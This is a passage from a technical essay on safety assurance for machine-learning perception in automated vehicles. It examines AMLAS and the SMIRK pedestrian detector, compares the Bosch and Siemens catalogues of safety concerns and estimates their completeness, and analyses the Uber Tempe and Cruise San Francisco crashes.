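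1. **Scoping.** The team takes the safety requirements from the system's hazard analysis and decides which ones the learned component has to meet. SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It can therefore fail by missing a pedestrian or by "ghost braking" for something else. Borg and colleagues rate a miss as more severe, but the driver can still brake. The driver can do nothing about ghost braking, which can also kill.
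2. **Requirements.** The team turns these into properties it can test in the network, covering at least performance and robustness. For example, SMIRK may miss pedestrians in at most 7% of images within 50 metres, and has to recognise them whatever their size, appearance or upright pose.
3. **Data.** The data has to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and the team divides it into development, internal test and verification sets. The simulator offered only eight human figures, so Borg and colleagues put different figures in each set.
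4. **Learning.** The developers train candidate networks, record the reasons for their design decisions and select a network that passes on the internal test data. SMIRK uses a small version of YOLOv5, an existing object detector.
5. **Verification.** People who did not develop the network test it on the verification data. For SMIRK, engineers from a different company did this.
6. **Deployment.** The team builds the network into the system and tests the whole. SMIRK went through 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with geometric shapes. Paterson and colleagues also require monitoring during operation.

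Borg and colleagues chose easy conditions: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is never sitting or lying down. Even so, AMLAS required 34 documents, data sets and other items of evidence.

### What the SMIRK tests found

YOLOv5 alone raised too many false alarms, so SMIRK also has an anomaly detector. This second network compresses each image and rebuilds it, less accurately when the image is unlike those it was trained on. If the rebuilt image differs too much from the original, SMIRK rejects the object and doesn't brake. The table gives the results on the 208,884 verification images.

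| Requirement | Limit | YOLOv5 alone | With anomaly detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

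The detector also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm, and its largest error was 12.8 cm. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the last row of the table shows that it misses one of them as written. That requirement is that 99% of five-frame sequences contain no more than one miss. SMIRK achieved 97.7%, which meets only the 97% limit used in their results.

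A more serious problem is that most of the correct detections the anomaly detector rejected were of one figure, a male construction worker. It turned 2,762 correct detections into misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of these were images of him. The paper reports him under "males", but he is the only man in the verification data. The three human figures went through the same scenarios, so he should account for about 29,000 of the 87,000 pedestrian images within 50 metres. SMIRK therefore missed him in roughly 9% of those images, which is above the 7% limit, even though the average over all three figures is 3.2%.

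The likely reason is his clothing. The anomaly detector had learned from images of three people in casual or business clothes. The internal test data showed two more people dressed in similar ways, and on those images the detector added only about 20 misses. Fresh verification data revealed a weakness that the developers' own test could not, which supports AMLAS's rule that the verification set be separate. But the requirement was an average, and children were the only group that Borg and colleagues examined in more detail.

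Once SMIRK rejects an object, it treats that object as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter. One wrong rejection can therefore make it ignore a person in every later frame, even if YOLOv5 detects the person.

The driving tests did not show this problem. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. The construction worker appeared in four scenarios, and Borg and colleagues repeated each one with slightly different parameter values, making eight tests. If SMIRK failed to respond to him in 9% of encounters, it would still pass eight independent tests almost half the time.

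The evidence on false alarms is also limited because it comes from spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, which show little about how SMIRK would react to a dog or a shadow. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that using a simulator makes such negative examples particularly less valid. The false alarm count can also be too high, because a badly drawn box around a real pedestrian counts as a false alarm even though braking would be right. Borg and colleagues switched the anomaly detector off for objects closer than ten metres, where its results were highly unreliable, and they stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

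### Brittleness under four kinds of evidence

SMIRK's driving tests varied the pedestrian, the distance and the speeds, but not the quality of the camera image. A network can also fail to detect a pedestrian after a small change in the image, a concern listed as brittleness in Bosch's list. Burton sorts safety case evidence into four categories, and each contributes something different on brittleness.

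A measured failure rate is the most direct evidence. SMIRK braked in all 50 pedestrian runs, counting the repeats with changed numbers. If these were a random sample of encounters, we could be 95% confident that it fails to brake in fewer than about 6% of encounters. Such a rate covers failures from all causes, including brittleness, so it is close to what a safety case needs. But it doesn't show how much brittleness contributes, and a small change not covered by the tests could still cause a miss.

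Evidence of the second kind measures the weakness itself. Developers can alter test images and see when the detector fails, or sometimes prove that no change below a certain size will alter its answer. In an example from Paterson and colleagues, a stop-sign detector falls below its required score once simulated fog exceeds a strength of 0.5. If the fog on the road stays below that level, the developers can argue that the detector is robust enough. However, any proof covers only the images in the test set, and the developers must also show that simulated fog affects the network as real fog does. The proof methods also don't yet work on networks as large as many used in industry.

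Abrecht and colleagues warn that an evaluation has to measure the concern it is meant to address. A network that copes with random noise could still fail when somebody puts a specially designed sticker in the scene, so a noise test is poor evidence that the network can withstand such stickers.

Even a good measurement of brittleness is not a failure rate. Many methods only determine whether a harmful change exists near a given image. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) instead estimates what share of small changes leads to an error. It combines this with the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use, to get the probability that the network misclassifies a random input. This is an improvement because it connects robustness with risk, but nobody knows the exact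 operational profile for automated driving.

The third category covers measures that catch errors during operation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that brittleness makes a detector miss two pedestrians in 1,000 encounters, and that a comparison with radar catches 90% of these misses. That leaves one uncaught miss in 5,000 encounters. The 90% figure has to come from tests on misses caused by brittleness, and it could be too high if heavy rain disturbs both the camera and the radar. Whether radar can catch misses also depends on the system's design. SMIRK has a radar, but the car brakes only if the camera network also recognises a pedestrian, so the radar can't make up for a miss.

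Burton also distinguishes scattered errors from consecutive ones, which an average miss rate doesn't do. Software that tracks a pedestrian over time can compensate for a single missed frame, but has more trouble with ten in a row.

The last category is measures taken during design, such as training on altered images. These show that the developers have acted on a cause of brittleness, but not that they succeeded. To show that, the developers need to measure the failure rate and the weakness again. The network may also remain brittle to changes that were not in the training images.

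Burton combines the categories in a formula, given here in slightly simplified form:

*E*ₖ ≥ *VT*ₖ and *OT*ₖ ≥ *DC*ₖ for every weakness *k* ⇒ 1 − λ ≥ *AC*

*E*ₖ is the test result for weakness *k*, and *VT*ₖ is the target it has to reach. *OT*ₖ is the share of the resulting errors that the system catches in operation, and *DC*ₖ is the share it has to catch. On the right, λ is the failure rate of the whole machine learning system, and *AC* is the lowest acceptable probability that the system does what it should. Design measures have no separate term because they work by improving the test results.

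The arrow stands for an inductive judgement, not a proof. Burton calls it a "leap of faith" that developers should make as small as possible. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) shows how difficult this is for an object detector. It defines a simple safety criterion and translates the argument into logical formulas, but the deduction fails when the argument becomes quantitative. The paper describes this as a limitation of existing methods based on Dempster–Shafer theory, which combines degrees of belief from different sources. Evidence is also harder to combine when its sources share a weakness. SMIRK's image tests and driving tests, for example, come from the same simulator, so a flaw in it could affect both.

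### What each route leaves to judgement

AMLAS requires the team to define robustness but lets experts decide what the model must be robust against. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues list rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and how much of it is hidden. They mention sensor noise as another possibility but leave it off the list, which also omits stickers designed to fool the network. Bosch's entry on brittleness would give an engineer reason to ask about both. Borg and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of SMIRK's safety case because ISO 21448 doesn't cover them.

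A concern list could also have helped with the construction worker. "Insufficient data representation" is on the Siemens list, and an engineer who applied it to the anomaly detector as well as to YOLOv5 would probably have noticed that nobody in the training images wore work clothes. AMLAS also requires complete data, and Borg and colleagues wrote that the data should include every type of pedestrian in the ODD. The part of the collection used for training did not include every type, although the full collection did.

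AMLAS also leaves the choice of metric open. The stop-sign detector has to find signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and locate signs to within 1.2 metres. Paterson and colleagues replace these with one requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the detector finds with how many of its detections are right. A detector that never raised a false alarm but missed 8% of the signs could score 0.92 and pass, although it misses more than the 5% allowed. However, they say the team has to justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies all three original requirements. Bosch's entry on safety-agnostic metrics would give the team more specific guidance on what to look for.

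The process-led route is better at showing what an error means for the vehicle. A list of weaknesses doesn't determine whether a miss is worse than a false alarm. In SMIRK this depends partly on the driver, who can brake for a missed pedestrian but can't prevent ghost braking. In a car without a driver, a miss would be much more dangerous, and a limit of 7% would be hard to defend even with the same network.

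Following the process also reveals problems that arise after training. For example, a car's computer may need a lighter software library that stores the network's parameters less precisely, so AMLAS requires the team to retest the network on the hardware that will run it. Some of the published lists cover such problems only partly. The Siemens list has an entry on hardware, but Bosch's list, which concentrates on perception, has none. Deployment can also reveal new hazards. Paterson and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer that could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The original hazard analysis had not included this, so the team had to re-evaluate it.

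Supporters of AMLAS can reply that its generality is an advantage, because the process does not presume which weaknesses a model has. A team that used a ready-made list for a new kind of model could waste time on the problems of older ones and miss those that matter. The use of AMLAS on the "AI Clinician", which recommends doses of fluids and drugs for sepsis, supports this reply. The system uses reinforcement learning, so it learns from the results of actions instead of from labelled examples, and the Bosch list excludes networks whose outputs change their later inputs. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers were able to define unsafe treatments and work out how the model's recommendations could contribute to them without a ready-made list of the model's weaknesses.

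The reply is much weaker for pedestrian detectors, because engineers already know many of the detectors' weaknesses and have little reason to rediscover them in each project. AMLAS also makes assumptions. It focuses on supervised learning, and its four data properties reflect experience of what goes wrong with training data. Paterson and colleagues leave open how to define precise metrics and how to justify the data properties in terms of safety.

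The two routes are therefore more useful together. A team could follow AMLAS from the hazard to the finished system and use a list of concerns when writing the robustness and data requirements. For SMIRK, that would have meant applying the list to the anomaly detector as well, and setting a limit on misses for each type of pedestrian instead of one limit for all.

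## What it would take for a catalogue to be complete

A team that follows AMLAS and checks its work against a list of concerns depends on the list being complete. If the list omits a concern that matters for a pedestrian detector, quite possibly nobody will look for it, and the assurance case's claim that no relevant concern is missing will be false. Judging whether the list is complete requires first deciding what to compare it with.

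### Complete compared with what?

A catalogue is complete against the literature if it contains every published concern. This is the easiest standard to check, because researchers can publish their search terms and others can repeat the search. The Siemens list comes from the literature, though without published search terms. A careful search shows the compilers haven't overlooked a known problem, but it can't reveal a problem nobody has written about. Researchers also borrow concerns from each other's papers, so twenty papers that mention brittleness may all draw on the same two or three sources.

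Engineers can instead compare the catalogue with a causal model of the system, which describes its parts, its surroundings and how they affect each other. They go through every part and link and ask how it could go wrong. They can prove that they have covered everything in the model, but not that the model includes everything relevant.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) gives an example of such a proof. A language model carries out STPA on the paper's own analysis system. A fixed program creates one slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, 156 in total, and derives a safety constraint from each slot that applies. All 15 hazards are linked to at least one unsafe action, so coverage is complete "by construction". But a controller left out of the system model would have no slots. The language model also marked every slot as applicable, which is a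 little suspicious because some combinations usually make no sense. Filling every slot doesn't guarantee careful analysis either. When models from five vendors ran standard STPA on three hardware systems, their thoroughness differed by a factor of more than three.

The last standard is experience, which a catalogue meets if every AI-related cause of a known accident or incident matches an entry. A single unlisted cause shows that the catalogue is incomplete, but meeting the standard doesn't prove that it is complete, because the next accident may have a cause that isn't listed. Experience is also a weak standard for new technology, because many of the possible failures haven't had time to occur.

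### Matching Bosch's list with Siemens's

The matches below come from comparing the published descriptions of the entries. Neither company made these matches, and another reader might well judge some differently.

| Bosch concern | Nearest Siemens entry | Match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highly limited specifiability of the ODD | Inadequate specification of the ODD | Close |
| Insufficient coverage of the open-world ODD | Insufficient data representation | Close |
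| Distributional shift over time | Data drift (also concept drift) | Close |
| Leakage in the development cycle | Inappropriate data splitting | Close |
| Insufficient labelling quality | Incorrect data labels | Close |
| Susceptibility to data biases | Discriminative data bias | Partial: Siemens means only discrimination against people |
| Domain mismatch | Problems of synthetic data (also operational data issues) | Partial: a different camera or country can cause a mismatch too |
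| Idiosyncrasies of the model building process | Poor model design choices (also over- and underfitting) | Close |
| Uncertainty quantification challenges | Uncertainty concerns | Close |
| Brittleness | Lack of robustness | Close |
| Incomprehensibility | Lack of explainability | Close |
| Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | None | None |
| Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | Inadequate planning of performance requirements | Partial: Siemens asks for meaningful metrics but doesn't mention how dangerous an error is |
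| Unknown predictions for rare cases in the long tail | Unreliability in corner cases | Close |

Eight Siemens entries have no counterpart on Bosch's list: degree of automation, development documentation, transparency to end users, hardware, untrustworthy data sources, lack of data understanding, privacy, and data poisoning. Several of these are outside Bosch's subject, which is the perception network. The omission of data poisoning is harder to justify, because an attacker who adds manipulated images to a street-scene dataset could directly damage a car's detector. An engineer could classify this under poor labels, but someone checking for careless annotation won't necessarily check for deliberate tampering.

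The Siemens list has no entry on misalignment and only briefly covers the problem of evaluation that ignores safety. The power-grid team could therefore choose average accuracy as its metric, consider it meaningful, and never ask whether the network misses the faults most likely to start a fire.

### Estimating what both lists missed

Ecologists have a method, called capture-recapture, for estimating how many animals they haven't seen. Suppose they catch 100 fish in a pond, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 80 fish and find marks on 20. A quarter of the second catch has marks, so the 100 marked fish are probably about a quarter of all the fish, and the pond holds about 400. In general,

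*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two catches, *m* is the number of fish in both, and *N* is the estimated total.

If the two lists were random, independent samples of all safety concerns, their overlap would give an estimate of the total number, *N*. With 14 and 24 entries and ten close matches (*m*), *N* would be 14 × 24 / 10, or about 34. The lists together contain 28 different concerns, so about six would be missing from both. Counting the three partial matches as well raises *m* to 13 and lowers *N* to about 26. The lists then contain 25 different concerns, and only about one would be missing.

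The estimate gets worse if one counts the matches from the Siemens side. Concept drift, operational data issues and overfitting each share a Bosch concern with another entry, so 16 Siemens entries have at least a partial counterpart. With *m* = 16, *N* is 21, fewer than the 24 entries on the Siemens list alone. This can't happen with fish, because each fish is a single unit. But an author can split one concern into four, as the Bosch engineers did when they revised their list, and this changes every count even though the list covers much the same problems.

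The method also assumes that every concern could have appeared in either list. A list about perception networks, for example, would not include the degree of automation. Such differences in scope reduce the overlap between the lists and make the estimated total too high.

The most serious problem is that the lists aren't independent. Schnitzer and colleagues cite Bosch's 2020 paper as a source for eight of their entries, and seven of those are among the ten close matches. The other three, on design choices, explainability and uncertainty, all cite a survey of AI safety methods that Abrecht co-wrote. Every close match can therefore be traced to a publication with a Bosch author, so a large overlap is to be expected. This dependence between the lists makes the estimate too low.

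One possible correction is to remove the eight entries that cite the 2020 paper, which leaves 16 entries with three close matches and raises *N* to about 75. Also removing the three entries that cite the survey leaves no close matches, so the formula divides by zero. These corrections go too far, because the Siemens engineers would have found some of the concerns anyway. Their entry on robustness, for example, has three other sources. But an estimate that could be anywhere from 21 to 75 is of no use for an assurance case.

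A fairer trial would have two teams agree on what counts as one concern, then analyse the same system without contact. The estimate might then be meaningful, although both teams would probably have read the same papers, so their analyses might not be fully independent.

### Where the gaps come from

The most obvious source of gaps is scope. Both lists suit the systems their compilers had in mind, so a new type of model can raise concerns that neither group had reason to consider. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, gives large language models as an example, because they are so complex and flexible that developers struggle to set any reasonable safety requirements for them.

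Concerns can also combine. Abrecht and colleagues note that confidence values become less reliable on data unlike the training data. Drift can therefore make a detector worse and also weaken a safeguard that uses those values to catch its mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector misses 1% of people and that low confidence values flag 90% of the misses, which leaves one uncaught miss per 1,000 people. If drift doubles the misses, there are two uncaught misses per 1,000. If instead the safeguard catches only half of the misses, there are five. If both happen, there are ten. A team that assessed each concern separately could accept both and still end up with ten times as many uncaught misses.

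Developers following the Siemens process are supposed to consider trade-offs between concerns when they choose remedies. But 24 entries form 276 pairs, and no team is likely to examine them all.

### When every part works

Harm can also arise from the interaction of components that each meet their specification. In an invented example, a train runs at 120 km/h with a detector that reliably reports people at up to 650 metres. On dry rails the train brakes at 0.9 m/s² and needs about 620 metres to stop. On wet leaves it brakes at 0.6 m/s² and needs about 930 metres. The detector reports a person at 650 metres and the brakes work, but on wet leaves the train still hits the person. No entry on either list would lead an engineer directly to this accident, because nothing is wrong with the network.

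Dobbe makes this objection to AI safety research generally, drawing on Leveson's work. In Leveson's view, safety is a property of the whole system, and reliable components are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. She writes that nearly all the serious software-related accidents of the previous twenty years came from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. Analysts should therefore look for hazards in the whole system, including the people who use it and the institutions around it.

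One of Dobbe's examples is software that predicts where crimes will happen. Developers can test its output for bias and correct it. But if the police already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, they will still make more arrests there, and the arrest records may become training data for the next version. Developers would not find this loop by testing the model alone.

Dobbe also discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud and a risk classification system played a part. He analyses the case using Leveson's four conditions for any controller, human or automatic: a goal that includes safety constraints, the ability to act, a way to observe the state of the process it controls, and an adequate model of how that process behaves. The Dutch system could act, but it used illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards, and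 took no account of what a false accusation does to a family.

Systems also change after release. Dobbe cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who found that systems tend to move towards higher risk, especially under pressure to cut costs. On the railway, for example, a depot might start cleaning the camera lenses every month instead of every week. A list that developers used before release doesn't help with such changes unless somebody keeps using it.

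The usual reply is that a catalogue is meant to supplement hazard analysis, not replace it. The train's engineers can use STPA to arrive at the statement "the detector reports a clear track although a person is there", then use the catalogue to find possible reasons a network would do that. Dobbe himself concedes that system-safety methods aren't straightforward to apply to AI.

But the reply only works if somebody does the system-level analysis. A developer who has dealt with every listed concern has an argument that covers the network but not the train. The Siemens list includes a few wider entries, and those on bias, automation and transparency would have prompted useful questions about the Dutch system, but none of them covers whether a wrongly accused family can appeal.

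### Deriving a list instead of collecting one

Engineers can derive a catalogue's entries from a few questions whose answers divide up all the possibilities, rather than taking them from earlier papers. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, do this for the outputs of a learned component. They ask whether the developers anticipated this kind of output when they validated the model, and whether the output is accurate. The combined answers give four "hazard contribution modes", or ways an output can contribute to a hazard.

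| | Accurate output | Output with an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Expected** | A network correctly locates lane markings that no longer apply, and the car moves into the next lane | Sensor errors make the edge of the lane seem further away than it is, and the car leaves the lane |
| **Unexpected** | A drone banks left to avoid a collision, as its training rewarded, but the rules for a head-on encounter require both aircraft to bank right | A network misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background, and the car doesn't brake |

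Here, an output is accurate if it lies within set bounds around a reference value, which is either the correct answer or the best value according to the model's training objective. The requirement may allow a larger error than these bounds, and the safety threshold is separate from both because it comes from the system as a whole.

Suppose a network estimates the distance to the edge of a narrow lane. An estimate within 5 cm of the true distance counts as accurate, and the requirement allows errors of up to 20 cm. But if the network overestimates the distance by more than 3 cm, a wheel may cross the edge. An overestimate of 4 cm is therefore unsafe even though it counts as accurate, and an overestimate of 10 cm is both inaccurate and unsafe even though it meets the requirement.

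The accurate but hazardous outputs are the most useful part of the scheme. Bosch's causal chain depends on a wrong or missing output, so an engineer who follows it could easily overlook the hazard from a network that locates the old lane markings perfectly. Bosch's entry on misalignment probably covers this case, but only in very general terms.

The four modes cover every accurate or inaccurate value a network could produce, but only because they include very little about causes. The causes Smith and colleagues give are familiar problems such as poor sampling, changes in the data and insufficient validation. The scheme also fits correct but late answers badly, because it measures only the distance from a reference value. Smith and colleagues exclude interactions between components, say the modes aren't meant to be complete, and recommend using them alongside FMEA.

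Burton's 2026 proposal, *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, includes a system's surroundings from the start. A structural causal model consists of variables and equations for how each variable depends on others. The proposal combines such equations with fixed constraints and probabilities to describe the conditions under which the system can operate safely, in a form that people can read and a machine can check. It is meant for any field, not just driving.

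For the train, one equation would give the braking distance, *B* = *v*²/(2*a*), from the speed *v* and the deceleration *a*. Another would give the detection distance *D* from the fog, the state of the lens and the person's clothing. The train can't stop in time whenever *D* is smaller than *B*. An engineer who varied the inputs would soon find the accident on wet leaves, which a list of concerns about the network would miss. The engineer could also trace *D* back to its causes and ask which safety concern could affect each one.

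The result still depends on the variables somebody chose to include. If the model has no variable for low sun, calculation will not show that the detector fails at sunset. The University of York raises the same problem for AI systems that use a model of the world to make decisions, asking how anyone can know that the model is adequate for safety assurance.

### Experts and language models compared

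Language models can also suggest hazards, and a few studies have compared them with people. *Beyond Words* (2024) tested human experts and five language models, including a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, on scenarios from mission-critical risk analysis. The experts were significantly more accurate. The models found a larger share of the risks in the reference answers, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Only the models added risks that were missing from the reference answers, a gain of 28% (*p* = 0.0115). The paper concludes that language models can discover risks that humans couldn't, but the result shows only that these experts didn't find them. The models tested are now several generations old.

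SafeTRANS's more recent *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* compares experts with a tool built around a language model. The model first drafts a description of the system and its requirements. After people review the draft, the model proposes hazards, using safety documents that the tool retrieves. On one limited case from collaborative manufacturing, the tool identified better hazards than an off-the-shelf language model and took less expert effort than traditional workshops, but its list was less complete than the one the experts produced alone. The abstract gives no numbers for these results.

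The retrieved documents serve roughly the same purpose as a catalogue, so comparing the tool with the off-the-shelf model comes close to testing the effect of a catalogue. But the two also differ in their review steps and prompts, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the documents. Running the tool with and without the documents would be a better test.

*SAFARI* (2026) describes most earlier work on language models in hazard analysis as studies of particular cases or systems. It offers a larger benchmark that tests several leading models on real hazard analyses from industry. The models have to formulate hazardous events and rate how severe they are, how often people are exposed to them, and how well a driver could control them. Such a benchmark is valuable, but it measures agreement with experienced engineers rather than completeness. A model may even lose points for finding a hazard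 the engineers overlooked.

None of these studies compares engineers who have a catalogue of AI safety concerns with engineers who don't.

### Recording doubt in the assurance case

Nobody can prove that a catalogue is complete, so an assurance case needs a way to record and address doubts about completeness. Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, provides one. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method breaks a claim into simpler claims and adds a "side claim" to justify the step. If developers break "the AI part is acceptable" into one claim for each listed concern, the side claim is that the list is complete. A reviewer can then attach defeaters (reasons for doubt) to the side claim, and the developers have to answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

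For the train, the record might look like this:

| Defeater | Response | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The list has no entry on data poisoning | The developers trace every training image to its source and check that nobody has altered it | Answered |
| Nobody has assessed drift and unreliable confidence values together | The developers will test the confidence values on recent images | Open until the test |
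| The detector's range is too short on wet leaves | The train runs more slowly when the rails are slippery | Answered elsewhere in the case |
| There may be a concern that nobody has described yet | The operator monitors the train in service and reports anything unusual | Accepted as a remaining risk |

Every honest assurance case will include the last defeater. ISO 21448 treats unknown driving scenarios similarly. Developers have to show that the remaining risk from these scenarios is acceptable, then monitor vehicles in the field to check their estimate of that risk and find new risks.

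Chen and colleagues also want to make it harder to overlook part of the argument. They divide the work into requirements, verification and validation, and the time after deployment, then divide each into steps. At each step they go through six headings borrowed from manufacturing quality control: man, machine, method, material, measurement and environment. Under "man", for example, a team might notice after deployment that nobody is responsible for responding to a drift alarm. The grid is a good prompt, but as with the 156 slots, a team can fill it in completely and still miss something important.

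Assurance 2.0 aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement. A claim that a catalogue is complete can hardly meet this standard, since one new paper could refute it. Developers can more easily defend the narrower claim that they have dealt with every concern on certain named lists and every gap reviewers pointed out. If an accident then turns out to have a cause on none of the lists, it becomes a new defeater, and the developers have to reopen the case.

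## Automated-driving accidents checked against the catalogues

Accidents can show whether a list of safety concerns misses something important, if they have been investigated in enough detail to separate their causes. Three American cases qualify. In 2018 a test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In 2023 a driverless taxi dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco. In 2025 and 2026 driverless taxis repeatedly passed stopped school buses. The matches below come from comparing published accounts with the Bosch and Siemens lists. Neither the investigators nor the two companies made these matches, and some are debatable.

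### Tempe, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system was driving itself through Tempe at about 72 km/h. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the collision in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

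| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of the woman | Predicted movement | Car and operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects her about 107 metres ahead; the operator has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | No reaction |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | No reaction |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No reaction |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane | No reaction |
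| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | No reaction |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No reaction |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Steering around her is no longer possible; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
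| 0.02 | Not reported | Not reported | The operator starts to steer, at 63 km/h |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software never predicted that she would walk into the car's lane. It predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and a "goal" typical of its class, so it normally expected a vehicle in a lane to continue along that lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. An object classed as "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Because the woman's class kept changing as she crossed the road, the software repeatedly started again from a single position.

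Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. It then held off braking for one second, without alerting the operator, because Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the car braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed down gently.

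A rough calculation shows how this design affected the impact speed. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was travelling at 70 km/h and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Stopping at 7 m/s² takes about 27 metres, so the car could not have avoided the crash within Uber's braking limits. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would still have reduced the impact speed to about 28 km/h. With Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up, the speed would have fallen only to about 56 km/h. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, quadrupled the build-up limit and let the car brake hard even if this would only make a collision less severe.

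The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on, assuming ideal sensors. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

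The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the impact, the final time for about five seconds, and looked up one second before the car hit. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. Supervisors rarely watched the video of the operator, and the company had no safety department or formal safety plan.

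### Matching the Tempe factors

| Contributing factor | Bosch's list | Siemens's list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The classification kept changing | Brittleness | Lack of robustness |
| The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian | Doubtful: insufficient coverage of the open-world ODD | Doubtful: insufficient data representation |
| The software discarded her earlier positions | None | Doubtful: poor model design choices |
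| The software did not expect people to cross away from crosswalks | Doubtful: misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | Doubtful: inadequate specification of the ODD |
| Braking waited one second, and the car would not brake hard just to soften a crash | None | None |
| Volvo's emergency braking was off | None | None |
| The operator was looking at her phone | None | Doubtful: inappropriate degree of automation |
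| Uber had removed the second operator and rarely checked on the first | None | None |
| Uber had no safety department or safety plan | None | None |
| The woman, probably impaired by drugs, crossed in front of the car | None | None |
| Arizona did little to oversee the testing | None | None |

Only the changing classification clearly matches a catalogue entry. Bosch's entry on brittleness includes outputs that flicker from one video frame to the next. The Tempe classifications were based on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, rather than on video, but the problem is the same.

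It's harder to say why the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because the NTSB gives two explanations. In one passage it blames a design that did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and in another it says that identifying objects is difficult for any such system. The catalogue entries on coverage and data representation fit well if the software had learned from too few people pushing bicycles, but not if a rule about crosswalks was responsible.

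The rule that discarded earlier positions is a flaw in the tracking software. "Poor model design choices" could be stretched to cover it, but Schnitzer and colleagues illustrate that entry with a developer who picks an unsuitable model for a problem. Uber's remedy also counts against the match. The company changed the rule so that an object keeps its history when its class changes, which would have helped even if the classifications had kept changing.

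The failure to expect jaywalkers also wasn't caused by a world too complicated to specify. Uber trained its operators to deal with jaywalkers, and they said they encountered them routinely. The company intended the car to avoid pedestrians everywhere, but its specification for predicting their paths assigned pedestrians a goal only near crosswalks. Bosch's misalignment entry describes this mismatch well, except that the entry is about neural networks and this looks like a rule that somebody wrote.

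The woman's crossing, by contrast, has no matching catalogue entry because it is the triggering condition in ISO 21448's causal chain, and triggering conditions don't belong on a list of weaknesses.

The NTSB's formal findings make the result look worse for both lists. It names the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It lists as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency, along with the woman's crossing and Arizona's lack of oversight. None of these is a perception failure, which the NTSB thought Uber should have expected from an experimental system.

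### San Francisco: the car that moved on

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk in San Francisco. She ended up in front of a driverless taxi in the next lane, operated by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise. The taxi ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the sequence in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from a legal and technical investigation that Cruise had commissioned.

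The taxi had tracked the woman for more than half a minute. Almost five seconds before it hit her, it predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them, but its software did not account for that possibility. The Nissan hit her about two seconds later, and the taxi's software soon lost track of her, apart from intermittent detections. She entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Braking at that moment would have avoided hitting her, but the command to brake came half a second later, and the taxi hit her at 30 km/h.

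The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the taxi started moving again to pull over, a routine meant to leave it somewhere safe. It dragged the woman for about six metres, until her body made a wheel slip and the software stopped the car. The taxi was already moving again when remote staff connected.

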